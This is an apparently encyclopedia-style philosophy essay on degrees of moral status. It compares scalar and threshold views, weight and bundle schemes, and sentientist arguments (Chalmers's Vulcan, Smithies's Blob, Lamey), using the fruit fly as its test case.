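# Partial and Primitive Moral Status: Degrees, Thresholds and the Case of the Fruit Fly

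## What is moral status, and what is it to have only part of it?

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Human adults have moral status and cups do not. People have reasons to treat an entity with moral status in certain ways, and those reasons would remain even if it were of no use to anybody. Most philosophers use "moral standing" and "moral considerability" for the same idea.

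Many practical disputes depend on moral status, including whether abortion is permissible, what researchers may do to embryos and laboratory animals, how doctors should treat patients who will never regain consciousness, and whether people who want to clear a forest owe anything to the forest itself. People on different sides often disagree about what has moral status and how much it has. On the ordinary view, a dog matters for its own sake, though less than a person does. In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu (2021) report their impression that most people ascribe some status to other primates, many to other mammals, some to birds, reptiles and fish, and only a few to insects.

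The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, is near the bottom of that scale. Writers often cite it as an animal that feels nothing, though some biologists now doubt this, and hardly anyone thinks we owe it what we owe a person. That makes it a good case for asking how little moral status a thing could have, and which of its features would give it that status.

### For its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses a fingernail to illustrate the line between having no moral status and having the lowest status. A fingernail has no moral status, so nobody has to justify cutting it up and throwing it away. Doing the same to a being with even very low status requires a sufficient justification, though a modest benefit to someone else may be enough if the reason against destroying the being is very weak.

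In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum say that a being has moral status exactly when people have obligations about how they treat it and have those obligations for its own sake. The second condition is needed because people can also have obligations concerning things that lack moral status. Someone who wrecks another person's car may act wrongly, but the person she wrongs is the owner. Similarly, you can clip your own nails without explanation, but clipping a sleeping stranger's nails calls for one, and the stranger is the one who can demand it.

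DeGrazia and Millum then narrow the definition by requiring that X have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for X, and that the obligations rest on those interests. They also argue that only beings with pleasant or unpleasant experiences have interests, so the narrower definition excludes trees, and any fly that feels nothing, before anyone has examined them. They may be right, but that conclusion needs an argument, so the broader definition is the better place to start.

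Moral theories differ over what it means for a being to matter. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so for them a being matters if its pleasures and pains must be counted in that total. Other philosophers think that a being's moral status gives reasons that can conflict with producing the greatest total welfare, and that someone who ignores those reasons wrongs the being itself.

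### Indirect reasons

Immanuel Kant thought that animals have no moral status but that people should still avoid cruelty to them, because a person who gets used to hurting animals may go on to hurt people. Sebo (2014), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals*, distinguishes direct from indirect moral status. If a being has direct status, we must regard it as an end in itself. A being with only indirect status has no moral status in the usual sense, and we treat it well in order to comply with a duty to somebody else.

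Other indirect reasons are that the animal belongs to someone, or that its suffering upsets people who care about animals. DeGrazia and Millum argue that these cannot explain what is wrong with cruelty. They imagine someone who beats an ownerless bird to death for no good reason, knowing that nobody will ever find out. The act still seems wrong, and the natural explanation is what it does to the bird. Kant's reason could still apply, since the act may coarsen the attacker's character even if nobody finds out. Adding that this is the last thing the attacker ever does would exclude that reason too, and most people would probably still condemn the act.

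We have many indirect reasons to be careful with fruit flies. A geneticist may have spent years breeding a particular stock. A child who pulls the wings off flies may be learning to enjoy cruelty. These can be good reasons, and they would be just as good if the fly felt nothing and did not matter in itself.

### Full status, and less than full

Full moral status is the status people ordinarily attribute to adult humans. Its main component is a stringent presumption that others must not interfere with the being by killing it, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer, even to save several others like it or for the sake of art or justice. Some philosophers add a strong reason to aid the being, and some add a strong reason to treat it fairly. A farmer has to feed his cows and chickens, for example, but few people think he must also divide the food fairly among them.

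The presumption against interference applies whether or not the interference does any harm. It also excludes some opposing considerations, rather than outweighing them. If a man would enjoy killing somebody, for example, his enjoyment does not count in favour of the killing. In extreme cases, perhaps where a very large number of lives are at stake, other reasons can override the presumption, but even then there is something to regret. Full status still permits some kinds of interference. A seven-year-old has full status on the usual view, but adults may overrule her for her own good.

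Everyone with full moral status has it equally. On one common interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, this means that killing an old person is as wrong as killing a young one, other things being equal, even though the young person loses many more years. Kant and the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan thought that full status was the only kind, so that a being has all of these protections or none.

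Those who disagree with them believe in partial moral status, which is some moral status but less than full. Two further terms help to divide it up:

- Primitive moral status is the lowest status above none. This is a descriptive label and not an established term. It might consist of one very weak reason, say a reason not to cause the being pain, with no reason against killing it painlessly and no reason to help it.
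- Intermediate moral status is anything above the lowest and below the full. A dog might have it if there were a fairly strong reason not to kill dogs but no requirement to treat them fairly. McMahan has used the phrase more narrowly, for a level between most animals and persons where he places human infants and the higher primates.

A separate question is whether moral status increases smoothly (the scalar view) or changes at certain points (the threshold view).

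Not everyone uses these words in the same way. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers calls a being's status "partial" if it matters for its own sake *to any extent*. By this definition, a fly that matters even slightly has partial status, as do a chimpanzee and, strictly speaking, an adult human. So when Chalmers suggests that a property is sufficient for partial status, he is claiming that a being with that property matters to some extent for its own sake, without saying how much.

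McMahan, in *Suffering and Moral Status*, distinguishes moral *standing* from moral *status*, which most authors treat as synonyms. He considers a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memory, desires, hopes or fears, and so lives only in the present. If it painlessly ceased to exist and an exact duplicate had its pleasant experiences instead, he thinks nothing important would be lost. Yet there is a reason to stop its suffering for its own sake, which is never true of a plant. McMahan says this creature has moral standing but not moral status, because its experiences matter but the creature itself does not. In the more common vocabulary, it does have moral status, because there is something we should do for its sake, and that status is close to the primitive status just described.

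### A stronger reason is not a higher status

If you can save either a woman or a rabbit from a burning house, you should save the woman. She may simply have more to lose, so the case does not show that she has higher moral status. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary human adult and not very bad for most animals. If so, saving the woman does much more good, which could explain why you should save her even if the two had the same status.

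DeGrazia and Millum accept this kind of explanation. In their view, comparable interests count equally, so causing moderate pain to one sentient being is as bad as causing it to another. But a simple animal may have little at stake beyond having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, while a person also has relationships, projects and values to live by. Preserving the person's life ordinarily takes priority because the person would lose more by dying.

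We cannot work out a being's moral status just from how strong the reason to save it is. Assume, as a crude simplification, that the strength of this reason equals the size of the being's loss multiplied by the weight its status gives to that loss. If the reason to save a human is a thousand times stronger than the reason to save a fly, the human's loss might be a thousand times larger, with equal weights, or the loss might be ten times larger and the weight a hundred times greater.

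Evidence about status has to come from cases in which the losses are equal, or in which the being with less to lose seems to have the stronger claim. McMahan gives a case of the second kind. He compares killing a cow that would have lived contentedly for another ten years with killing a person, without her consent, who would have lived less contentedly for one more week. The cow has the stronger interest in going on living, but he suspects that most people think it worse to kill the person. The size of the loss can't explain that judgment. The person's higher status would explain it, though there may be other explanations, such as her ability to refuse consent, which a cow lacks.

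Special relationships can mislead us about moral status in the same way. A parent who kills his own child does something worse than if he had killed a stranger's child, even though the two children have the same moral status.

### Consciousness, sentience and nociception

Most arguments about the moral status of flies start from what flies can or cannot feel, and the terms involved are easy to confuse. Consciousness is subjective experience of any kind. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, compares a ball flying across a field with a child running after it. Physical facts determine the path of each, but only the child sees the sky or feels the air. A creature could have experiences without being able to reason or to reflect on having them.

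Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This good or bad quality is called "valence". Pain, hunger and breathlessness all have negative valence, so an animal might be sentient without feeling anything quite like human pain. An animal might also be conscious without being sentient. Birch mentions Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's speculation that the earliest nervous systems produced a sort of experiential static, like the white noise on an untuned television. An animal that experienced only this static would be conscious, but it would not be sentient unless the static felt pleasant or unpleasant.

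Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by the nervous system. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage, and warns that we cannot infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* explains that each can occur without the other. Under general anaesthetic, a patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise when the surgeon cuts, which is nociception without pain. After a stroke, damage to the nervous system can cause pain without nociception. A fly that jumps away from a hot surface therefore shows that it detects heat, but the jump alone does not show that it feels pain.

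The word "sentience" is also ambiguous, because some authors use it for consciousness in general and a few for mere responsiveness to stimuli. "Sentientism", the view that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, is therefore ambiguous too, and Chalmers distinguishes two versions. *Consciousness sentientism* makes moral status depend on the capacity for any experience at all, while *affective sentientism* makes it depend on the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On both views, dogs have moral status and stones don't. An animal whose only experience was static, which felt neither good nor bad, would have moral status only on the first view. Likewise, saying that fruit flies are not sentient could mean that they have no experiences, or only that none of their experiences feels good or bad.

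### The cases

On the common view, an adult human has full moral status and a dog has some lesser status. The status of a tree is more contentious. A tree is alive, and water is good for it in some sense, but there is little reason to think it experiences anything. Some environmental philosophers still hold that trees matter for their own sake, while McMahan denies that anyone can have a reason to act for the sake of a plant.

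The fruit fly has to appear in three versions:

- The feeling fly has experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant. A burn feels bad to it.
- The neutral fly has experiences, perhaps of light or of the smell of fruit, and none of them feels good or bad.
- The fly without experience detects heat and escapes from it, and there is nothing it is like to be that fly.

All three flies have nociception, and they can look exactly alike from the outside. There may well be no real insect like the neutral fly. Chalmers thinks it very plausible that if insects are conscious, they feel pain, because good and bad feelings seem to be among the most primitive forms of consciousness. The neutral fly is still useful because it is the only one of the three cases on which consciousness sentientism and affective sentientism differ.

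Scientists disagree about which description fits the animal. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021) argues that a nervous system cannot have any experiences without a particular specialised architecture. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) reports that adult flies meet six of eight criteria for evidence of pain, but adds that there is no definitive proof of pain in any insect.

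## In what ways can moral status come in degrees?

Saying that a dog has less moral status than a person could mean that the dog's pain counts for less than the same pain in a person. It could also mean that we owe the dog fewer things. For example, we might have a duty not to hurt it but no duty to treat it fairly. Someone can accept either claim without the other, and the choice makes a large difference to what we owe a fly.

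### DeGrazia's two models

*Moral Status as a Matter of Degree?* (DeGrazia, 2008) distinguishes two models, which *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* (Allegri, 2021) summarises. In the *unequal-consideration model*, the weight of an interest depends on whose interest it is. A human and a lizard both have an interest in not suffering, but on this model it is worse to cause the human pain than to cause the lizard the same amount.

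In the simple, two-tier form of this model, persons (rational and self-conscious beings) have full moral status and all other sentient beings share a lower one. In the more detailed sliding-scale form, status rises with mental complexity. Great apes and dolphins come a little below humans, followed by elephants and monkeys, then middling mammals, then rodents, and so on. Shelly Kagan, whose book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) prompted Allegri's paper, prefers a small number of levels. He places dogs, monkeys and whales above chickens, rabbits and mice, and puts fish and perhaps insects lower still.

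In the *unequal-interests model*, a lizard's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human, and differences in status come only from how much each being has at stake. DeGrazia thinks that a person usually loses much more by dying than a mouse does, and that such differences are large enough to justify saying that persons have higher moral status.

In *Response*, DeGrazia (1991) had already separated equal consideration from equal status. He wrote that denying differences in status has "fairly staggering implications", such as our having no more reason to save a person in a lifeboat than a trout. This example doesn't settle the matter, because his opponents can reply, as in the case of the burning house, that the person has more to lose. Allegri thinks their dispute is only verbal, since they can agree about how to treat every animal and disagree only about whether to call the result a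 difference in status.

The models differ on how much a fly's pain would count. If a burn hurt a fly exactly as much as a pinprick hurts a person, the fly's pain would count for less in the unequal-consideration model. In the unequal-interests model the two pains would count equally, and the fly would have a lower status only because it has little else at stake.

### Scales, ranges and thresholds

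*On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status* (Timmer 2023) offers a framework for describing any view on which moral status has degrees. The *continuum* is an ordering of all the degrees to which a being could have a status-conferring property, such as sentience. A *range* is an unbroken stretch of the continuum, and a *threshold* is the border between two ranges.

In a *scalar range*, a being with more of the property has higher moral status, whereas in a *non-scalar range*, every being has the same status, however much of the property it has.

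On the scalar view, a single scalar range covers the whole continuum. Status need not rise in proportion to the property it depends on. A small increase in sentience, for example, might add a lot of status near the bottom and very little near the top. On the threshold view, there are at least two ranges, and beings above a threshold have higher status than beings below it. Each range can be scalar or non-scalar. Timmer illustrates the possible combinations with a four-range view that, as far as he knows, nobody holds. On this view, status rises through the lowest and highest ranges and stays level within each of the two between.

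These distinctions help to classify views with misleading names. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum describe a sliding scale on which status rises from the simplest sentient creatures to persons and then levels off. In Timmer's terms, this is a scalar range followed by a non-scalar one, so the view has a threshold even if status does not jump there.

A being might also have several relevant properties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the capacity for preferences confers one level of status and consciousness confers a lower one. Someone who favours the scalar view might think that a being with both has slightly higher status than preferences alone would give it. A defender of the threshold view would disagree, holding that once a being has a property sufficient for a certain status, its status does not change if it has more of that property, uses it better,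 or also has properties sufficient only for the same or a lower status.

Each view faces a difficulty. If intelligence conferred moral status and the scalar view were true, more intelligent people would have a stronger right not to be killed than less intelligent people, which hardly anyone accepts. The threshold view can avoid this by placing all persons in a range within which moral status does not vary, but its defenders must then explain why the line falls where it does. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* calls the suspicion that any such line is arbitrary a pressing problem.

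Timmer sets aside the step from no moral status to some, which is the step that matters most for a fly. If sentience confers moral status, a fly without experience has no sentience to confer it, while a fly that feels has some, perhaps very little. A scalar view that starts at zero gives the fly that feels a little moral status. A threshold view could put it in the bottom tier, or could require more sentience than a fly has and give it no status.

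### Equality in the lower tiers

A *range property* is a property that all beings within a certain range have equally. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Holding a driving licence is an example. Drivers pass the test with different scores, but everyone who passes gets the same licence.

Philosophers often use this idea to explain how all persons can have equal moral status even though some are more rational than others. Timmer points out that a low or middle range of moral status can also be non-scalar, so that everything within it has equal status. In his example, if naturalness gave rivers moral status, all rivers might have the same status, lower than a human's, even though some rivers are more natural than others.

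Insects could form a non-scalar bottom tier. Suppose fruit flies and honeybees both feel pain, and bees have richer experiences. The two would still have the same moral status. An injury might matter more in the bee because it hurts the bee more, but equal pains would count equally. The two-tier form of DeGrazia's unequal-consideration model goes much further, since it puts all sentient beings that are not persons in one tier. A fly's pain would then count as much as an equal pain in a dog, and less than an equal pain in a person.

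Timmer notes that non-scalar tiers have an advantage when we know little about the beings we are comparing. Nobody can measure how sentient a fly is compared with a bee. We would need to estimate this to decide how much weight each should get within a scalar range, but for a non-scalar tier we only need to know that both belong in it. However, a mistake about an animal near the border can put it in the wrong tier.

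### Three kinds of priority

So far "higher status" has meant a position on a scale, but we also need to know how that position affects how anyone should act. In Timmer's framework, a being with moral status has a *bundle* of rights and interests that others have reason to protect. Degrees of status can be differences in the weight of those reasons, in the contents of the bundle, or in both. In a note, Timmer also mentions the philosopher Andrew Cohen's suggestion that a being's degree of status might correspond to how many others have obligations towards it. This fits badly with the usual assumption that moral status gives reasons to everyone.

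When the claims of a being with higher status conflict with those of a being with lower status, the higher being's claims can take priority in three ways:

- With *non-lexical priority*, they have more weight but can still lose. A minor harm to a human may be justified if it prevents a major harm to a mouse.
- With *lexical priority*, they always win, however much the lower being has at stake.
- With *exclusionary priority*, they disable the opposing reasons, so that there is nothing to weigh against them.

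The first two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the priority is non-lexical, and a person's pain has a thousand times the weight of an equal pain in a fly. If the pains add up, causing that pain to 1,001 flies is worse than causing it to one person. If the priority is lexical, causing it to one person is worse than causing it to a billion flies, even if the pain is only a pinprick.

Lexical and exclusionary priority can recommend the same action for different reasons. If the fly's claim loses to a claim with lexical priority, it still counts, and there may be something to regret. If the fly's claim is excluded by the person's claim, it has no force in that situation. Timmer suggests that exclusion might apply to appeals to the greater good. Perhaps nobody may override the rights of a being with high status for the greater good, while the rights and interests of beings with lower status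 lack this protection.

Lexical priority is easier to believe when it covers only part of a bundle. Timmer says preventing major damage to a river might justify a minor harm to a human, but the human's right not to be killed always takes priority over the river's interests. Similarly, someone could hold that a person should put up with a pinprick to spare a million flies from pain, but that no number of flies would justify killing her.

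The philosopher Rainer Ebert objects that a minor difference in the status-conferring property cannot explain such a major difference in protection. Timmer agrees that a major shift at a single threshold would be hard to justify, but he thinks lexical priority does not require one. Suppose there are three ranges, with flies in the lowest, dogs in the middle and persons in the highest. Persons could have non-lexical priority over dogs, and dogs over flies, while persons have lexical priority over flies because only those two are far enough apart.

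This removes the major shift at each threshold, but it creates a problem if harms add up. Suppose enough fly pains outweigh one dog's pain, and enough dog pains outweigh one person's pain. It seems to follow that a very large number of fly pains outweigh the person's pain, which lexical priority rules out. To keep the arrangement, one would have to deny either that the pains of different animals add up in this way, or that if A outweighs B and B outweighs C, then A outweighs C.

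### The size and content of a bundle

Bundles of rights and interests can differ in size (how many they contain) and in content (which ones they contain). Two bundles of different sizes must also differ in content, because the larger one contains something the smaller one lacks. But bundles of the same size can differ in content too.

Timmer illustrates this with children and adults, though he isn't sure the example is accurate. Perhaps children alone have a right to unstructured time for play, and adults alone have a right to self-determination. Neither group's bundle of rights would then contain all of the other's. It would not follow that children have higher or lower moral status than adults, and the reasons to protect the two bundles might be equally strong.

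Beings with the same right can also be owed different treatment. A badly injured person has a stronger claim to a doctor's time than someone with a scratch. Timmer thinks that both have the same right to adequate medical help, and that what counts as adequate depends on the injury and on the cost of treating it. We therefore can't tell what a being's bundle contains just from what it should receive on one occasion.

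A larger bundle of protections often goes with a higher moral status, but it doesn't have to. A theory might give a dog weak protections against pain, killing and confinement, while giving another animal, which lives entirely in the present, a very strong protection against pain and no other protection. Timmer concludes that there may be no single ranking of moral status when one animal has more protections and another has a stronger one. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to show that such cases are impossible or never arise in practice.

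We could rank the two animals by scoring each protection and adding up the scores, but the result would depend on the scores we chose. The ranking also wouldn't help much with decisions. If we had to hurt one of the animals, the one that lives in the present would have the stronger claim to be spared, but if we had to kill one painlessly, only the dog would have a claim.

### A person, a dog and a fly

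This example uses four protections: protection against pain, protection against killing, a claim to aid and a claim to fair treatment. It assumes that the fly can feel, and the weights are invented. In a pure weight scheme, every being has all four protections, but their weights differ between beings. In a pure bundle scheme, a protection has the same weight for every being that has it, but some beings have fewer protections. A mixed scheme varies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry outlines each of these approaches without working out its implications.

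| | Pure weight scheme | Pure bundle scheme | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | All four protections, full weight | All four protections, full weight | All four protections, full weight |
| Dog | All four, one tenth of the weight | Against pain and killing, full weight | Against pain and killing, one tenth of the weight |
| Fly | All four, one thousandth of the weight | Against pain only, full weight | Against pain only, one thousandth of the weight |
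| Killing the fly painlessly for convenience | A very weak reason against it | No reason against it for the fly's sake | No reason against it for the fly's sake |
| Causing the fly pain | A very weak reason against it | As strong a reason as against causing a person equal pain | A very weak reason against it |

All three schemes rank the person above the dog and the dog above the fly, but they differ on how to treat the fly.

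In the pure weight scheme, killing the fly for convenience needs a justification, but avoiding a minor nuisance would normally be enough. The reason against killing it is one thousandth as strong as the reason against depriving a person of something equally valuable, and a fly probably has little to lose. If it were just as easy to let the fly out of the window, we should do that. The reason against causing the fly pain is discounted in the same way. Oddly, the scheme also implies that we have a very weak reason to divide spilled sugar fairly between two flies.

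In the pure bundle scheme, killing the fly instantly with a swat needs no justification for the fly's sake. But using an insecticide that causes the fly an hour of pain needs as strong a justification as causing a person an hour of equal pain, and convenience would not be enough. If flies feel only faint pain, this is less extreme than it sounds, because the equal pain in a person would be an hour of very mild discomfort.

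In the mixed scheme, painless killing again needs no justification, and a modest benefit is enough to justify causing pain. Pulling off the fly's wings for no reason would still be wrong because of what it does to the fly. Of the three schemes, this one gives the fly the least protection while still giving it some, so it best matches primitive moral status.

Published theories can be more complicated than any of these. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum agree with the pure bundle scheme that a fly's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a person, but they add rights, which protect a being from sacrifice for the greater good. Persons have full rights because they understand their lives as a kind of story. Animals with some awareness of themselves over time, such as most dogs, have weaker rights, which a smaller benefit to others can override. These weaker rights are stronger in animals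 with more self-awareness. Sentient animals with no significant awareness of themselves over time have no rights.

This puts flies in the group without rights, if they feel anything at all. DeGrazia and Millum doubt that death would do more than trivial harm to a creature with such limited feelings, and say that killing a mosquito would not harm it significantly. They think it is reasonable to expect people not to harm insects gratuitously, but not to expect great efforts to avoid harming them. They say their theory includes degrees of moral status if the phrase means that having rights amounts to having a higher status, but not if it means that the same interests count for less in a being with lower status.

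The table would look different for the neutral fly. Protection against pain is useless to an animal that cannot feel pain, so the bundle and mixed schemes would give the neutral fly no useful protection. The weight scheme would still give it weak protection against killing, if an animal with no good or bad experiences can have moral status at all.

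## Is experience enough without pleasure or pain?

In 1789 the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham proposed that we should ask whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer built an argument on this idea in a passage of *Animal Liberation* (1975) that Lamey quotes in *Subjective experience and moral standing* (2016). Singer says that we have to take any being's suffering into account, but that if a being can neither suffer nor enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account. Like DeGrazia and Millum, he thinks that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. If so, the neutral fly has no more moral status than the fly without experience.

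Most of the dispute is about whether a being must be able to feel pleasure or pain to have interests. Singer says that drawing the boundary of moral concern at intelligence or rationality would be arbitrary, like drawing it at skin colour. That may be a good reason not to require intelligence, but it doesn't show that we should require more than consciousness. Lamey points out that Singer never considers an animal that is conscious but can't feel pleasure or pain. Later writers on animal ethics have mostly treated experience and the capacity for suffering as if they always occur together.

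### The philosophical Vulcan

To separate experience from pleasure and pain, Chalmers imagines a "philosophical Vulcan", a being that consciously perceives, thinks and acts but cannot feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. The name comes from *Star Trek*, though the Vulcans there have emotions and control them. As far as Chalmers knows, no human is a philosophical Vulcan, but a few people lack some of these feelings. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is insensitive to pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good experiences.

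A Vulcan would not eat good food for enjoyment. It could still pursue goals it judges important, such as advancing science or helping the people around it. Chalmers would not choose to become a Vulcan, since he thinks its experience is much poorer than ours. But a being can matter even if nobody would want to swap lives with it.

Suppose a runaway trolley will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans. Chalmers thinks we should not kill the five to save the one. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive. If the choice is between one Vulcan and one human, the joy or suffering in the human's future might decide the matter, but he finds killing the Vulcan roughly as serious as killing the human, and far more serious than killing a chicken. If he is right, a being can have full moral status without any capacity for feeling.

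For people who don't share these judgments, Chalmers adds an argument about humans whose feelings are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is puzzling that removing the last trace of feeling should remove all of their moral status. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow range of feeling seem to matter less than more emotional people, which Chalmers finds monstrous.

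A defender of affective sentientism can say that a person with faint feelings still has something at stake and a Vulcan doesn't, so the difference between them is not tiny. Chalmers may need a similar reply. If consciousness is what matters, a being with the dimmest possible experience has moral status and a being with no experience doesn't, and that difference also looks tiny. The argument is a stronger objection to the view that people's moral status rises with the strength of their feelings.

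### Can a Vulcan want anything?

One objection is that Vulcans are impossible because every experience feels at least slightly good or bad. Chalmers answers that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point between positive and negative. This makes neutral experiences believable, but it doesn't show that a being could have only neutral experiences. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, doubts the thought experiment when the Vulcan behaves much as a person does. He finds the possibility more worth considering in animals with simpler nervous systems, where the thought experiment doesn't have to preserve humanlike behaviour. A fly with only neutral experiences may therefore be easier to believe in than a Vulcan.

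Other critics allow that Vulcans are possible but deny that they have desires. On some theories, desiring something partly involves feeling pleasure on getting it, or at the thought of getting it. Vulcans would then have no desires and so, arguably, no interests. Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking". They argue that the brain has separate systems for each, so either can occur without the other. That shows only that an animal can sometimes be motivated without pleasure. Chalmers himself infers that a being with no capacity for pleasure could be motivated in the same way, because he sees no reason why it couldn't.

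Chalmers answers the objection that Vulcans don't care about anything by pointing out that they call certain things valuable and organise their lives around them. If caring requires feeling by definition, then Vulcans don't care, but they do something that looks a lot like valuing. This is his weakest reply, since a being with no experience might say and do the same things. Chalmers accepts, for the sake of argument, that such a being could have these unfeeling desires. He has the intuition that they are enough for moral status in a conscious creature, but he has no such intuition about an unconscious one. So he doesn't base the Vulcan's moral status on its desires alone, which leaves open whether consciousness alone would be enough.

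### Smithies's defence of feeling

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that a being has moral status if and only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure. He grants that Vulcans are conceivable, but thinks people often imagine them wrongly, for example as reserved, quietly contented scientists. A motorcyclist under a powerful anaesthetic may have no bodily sensations and still feel pleased that he survived his accident. A Vulcan lacks that sort of pleasure too, so it feels no satisfaction at its discoveries or disappointment at its failures.

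Smithies also thinks that the trolley cases are a poor guide to moral status. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a valuable artwork to save time on the way to work, but he thinks neither has moral status and both matter only because of their effects on beings that do. Chalmers responds by stipulating that the Vulcan's death has no consequences for anyone else, and he still finds killing it just about as bad. This answers the rainforest comparison, but it won't persuade a reader who makes the same stipulation and no longer sees anything wrong with killing the Vulcan.

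Smithies therefore tries to argue from two general principles. He calls them the Resonance Constraint and the Hedonic Constraint:

- Things can be good or bad for a being only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
- Those attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants.

The Resonance Constraint develops the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat attractive. Otherwise she could be completely alienated from her own good. Together, the two principles imply that a being that cannot feel pleasure has no welfare. Smithies assumes that only beings with welfare have moral status, so he concludes that Vulcans have none.

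Smithies supports the Hedonic Constraint with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a strange state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning the radios on. Smithies thinks Radioman has no reason at all to do it, even when he would lose nothing by it. To have a reason, he would need some disposition to feel pleased at the thought of the radio being on.

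Chalmers says that Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him some reason to do so, though not an especially good one. He adds that Vulcans are not much like Radioman, because they judge that their goals are important. Smithies replies that such a judgment cannot justify an action if it is unjustified, and that if it is justified, it merely passes on the justification of whatever reasons support it. Chalmers objects that we could use the same argument against any justified belief, including beliefs about mathematics. This regress of justification has familiar solutions. For example, some beliefs may be justified without further support, and others may support one another.

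Chalmers seems right that Vulcans can act for reasons, but it is less clear that this makes anything good *for them*. Imagine a Vulcan doctor who gets up at night to treat a patient because she judges that the patient needs her. Her reason for going might come entirely from the patient's welfare. Smithies allows that morality may give people reasons that do not depend on their desires, so he could accept that the doctor has a reason and still deny that she has any welfare of her own.

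### The Blob

Smithies also describes the Blob, a conscious being with no projects, which drifts on the bottom of the ocean and cannot move itself. It has sensations, perceptions and simple thoughts, such as the thought that something is red, but it is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Smithies asks what could make the Blob's life go better or worse for it. Moving red things closer would not benefit it, nor would taking them away harm it. He thinks we could damage or destroy the Blob, as we could a machine, but could not wrong it.

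Destroying the Blob would deprive it of consciousness, but Smithies thinks consciousness may be valuable without being valuable *for* the one who has it. Similarly, a planet full of plants may be better than a planet of bare rock, but it doesn't follow that being alive benefits each plant. Smithies considers what he would want if an accident left him in a permanent coma, and finds that he has no preference for hearing one monotonous tune in his head over experiencing nothing.

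Smithies also uses the philosopher Andrew Lee's example of a creature whose only experience is pain. If consciousness were a substantial benefit in itself, it could outweigh a mild enough pain, and the creature's life would be good for it overall. Smithies finds that implausible. Someone could avoid this conclusion by saying that consciousness in itself is only a tiny benefit. That view would suit anyone who thinks that a fly with experiences but no pleasure or pain matters very slightly.

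Chalmers also considers a simpler blob, which has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing more. He is much less sure that it has moral status than that Vulcans do. He is confident that the capacity for good or bad feelings is sufficient for moral status, and reasonably confident that conscious thought and the experience of acting are each sufficient too. He is only "somewhat inclined" to say the same of bare sensation. He tentatively proposes that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. If the blob had to be excluded, he would say instead that moral status requires conscious feeling, conscious thought or the experience of acting.

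Luke Roelofs proposes a middle position, *motivational sentientism*, on which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. These states can be feelings or judgments about what is worth doing, so Vulcans qualify and blobs do not. Chalmers prefers this to affective sentientism, though he worries that it leaves out "pure thinkers", imaginary beings that think about mathematics or philosophy but have no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He believes that killing one would be comparable to killing a human. He admits that a pure thinker may want to think, which would give it a motive.

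### Lamey's third level

Colin Klein and Andrew Barron argued that insects have subjective experience, but did not try to show that they feel pleasure or pain. In a commentary on their paper, Lamey considers insects that are conscious but feel neither. He thinks they could not have the same standing as animals that suffer, because causing suffering needs a justification, which suggests that the capacity to suffer is morally relevant in its own right. Merely conscious insects must then have either a lower standing or none.

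Lamey argues that a creature with experiences would have some moral standing even if it never felt pleasure or pain. He imagines one that is capable of both but never happens to feel either, because everything it encounters in its life is neutral. He thinks it would be wrong to kill this creature, even painlessly, just because we felt like it. It has a point of view on the world, and treating it like a plant or a stone would ignore that.

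This example doesn't establish as much as Lamey needs. His creature has the *capacity* for pleasure and pain, which is all that affective sentientism requires, so Singer could agree that killing it calls for a justification. A merely conscious insect lacks that capacity. Lamey also says that the creature has its own motivations and goals, and these might explain our reluctance to kill it.

If he is right anyway, there is a third level of moral standing. Self-conscious beings, such as ordinary adult humans, are at the top, followed by sentient animals and then merely conscious insects, which still rank above plants. Other things being equal, we should save a dog rather than one of these insects. We should save the insect rather than a plant if we can do so without giving up anything significant. As Lamey notes, the ranking leaves open how much an insect counts, so two might be enough to outweigh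 a dog, or even a thousand might be too few.

To be more precise, he uses McMahan's account of *psychological unity*, the degree to which a being's mental life holds together over time. A life has more unity if more of its mental states persist, if those states are richer, and if earlier and later states are more closely connected. A person who remembers a plan she made years ago and carries it out has a lot of unity. On this approach, a being with more unity loses more by dying.

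Klein and Barron credit insects with learning, memory and hunger, but don't say how much of each they have. Lamey thinks that anyone who believes insects have more than minimal memory has to prove it, and that without such proof we should assume insects have very little psychological unity and lose extremely little by dying.

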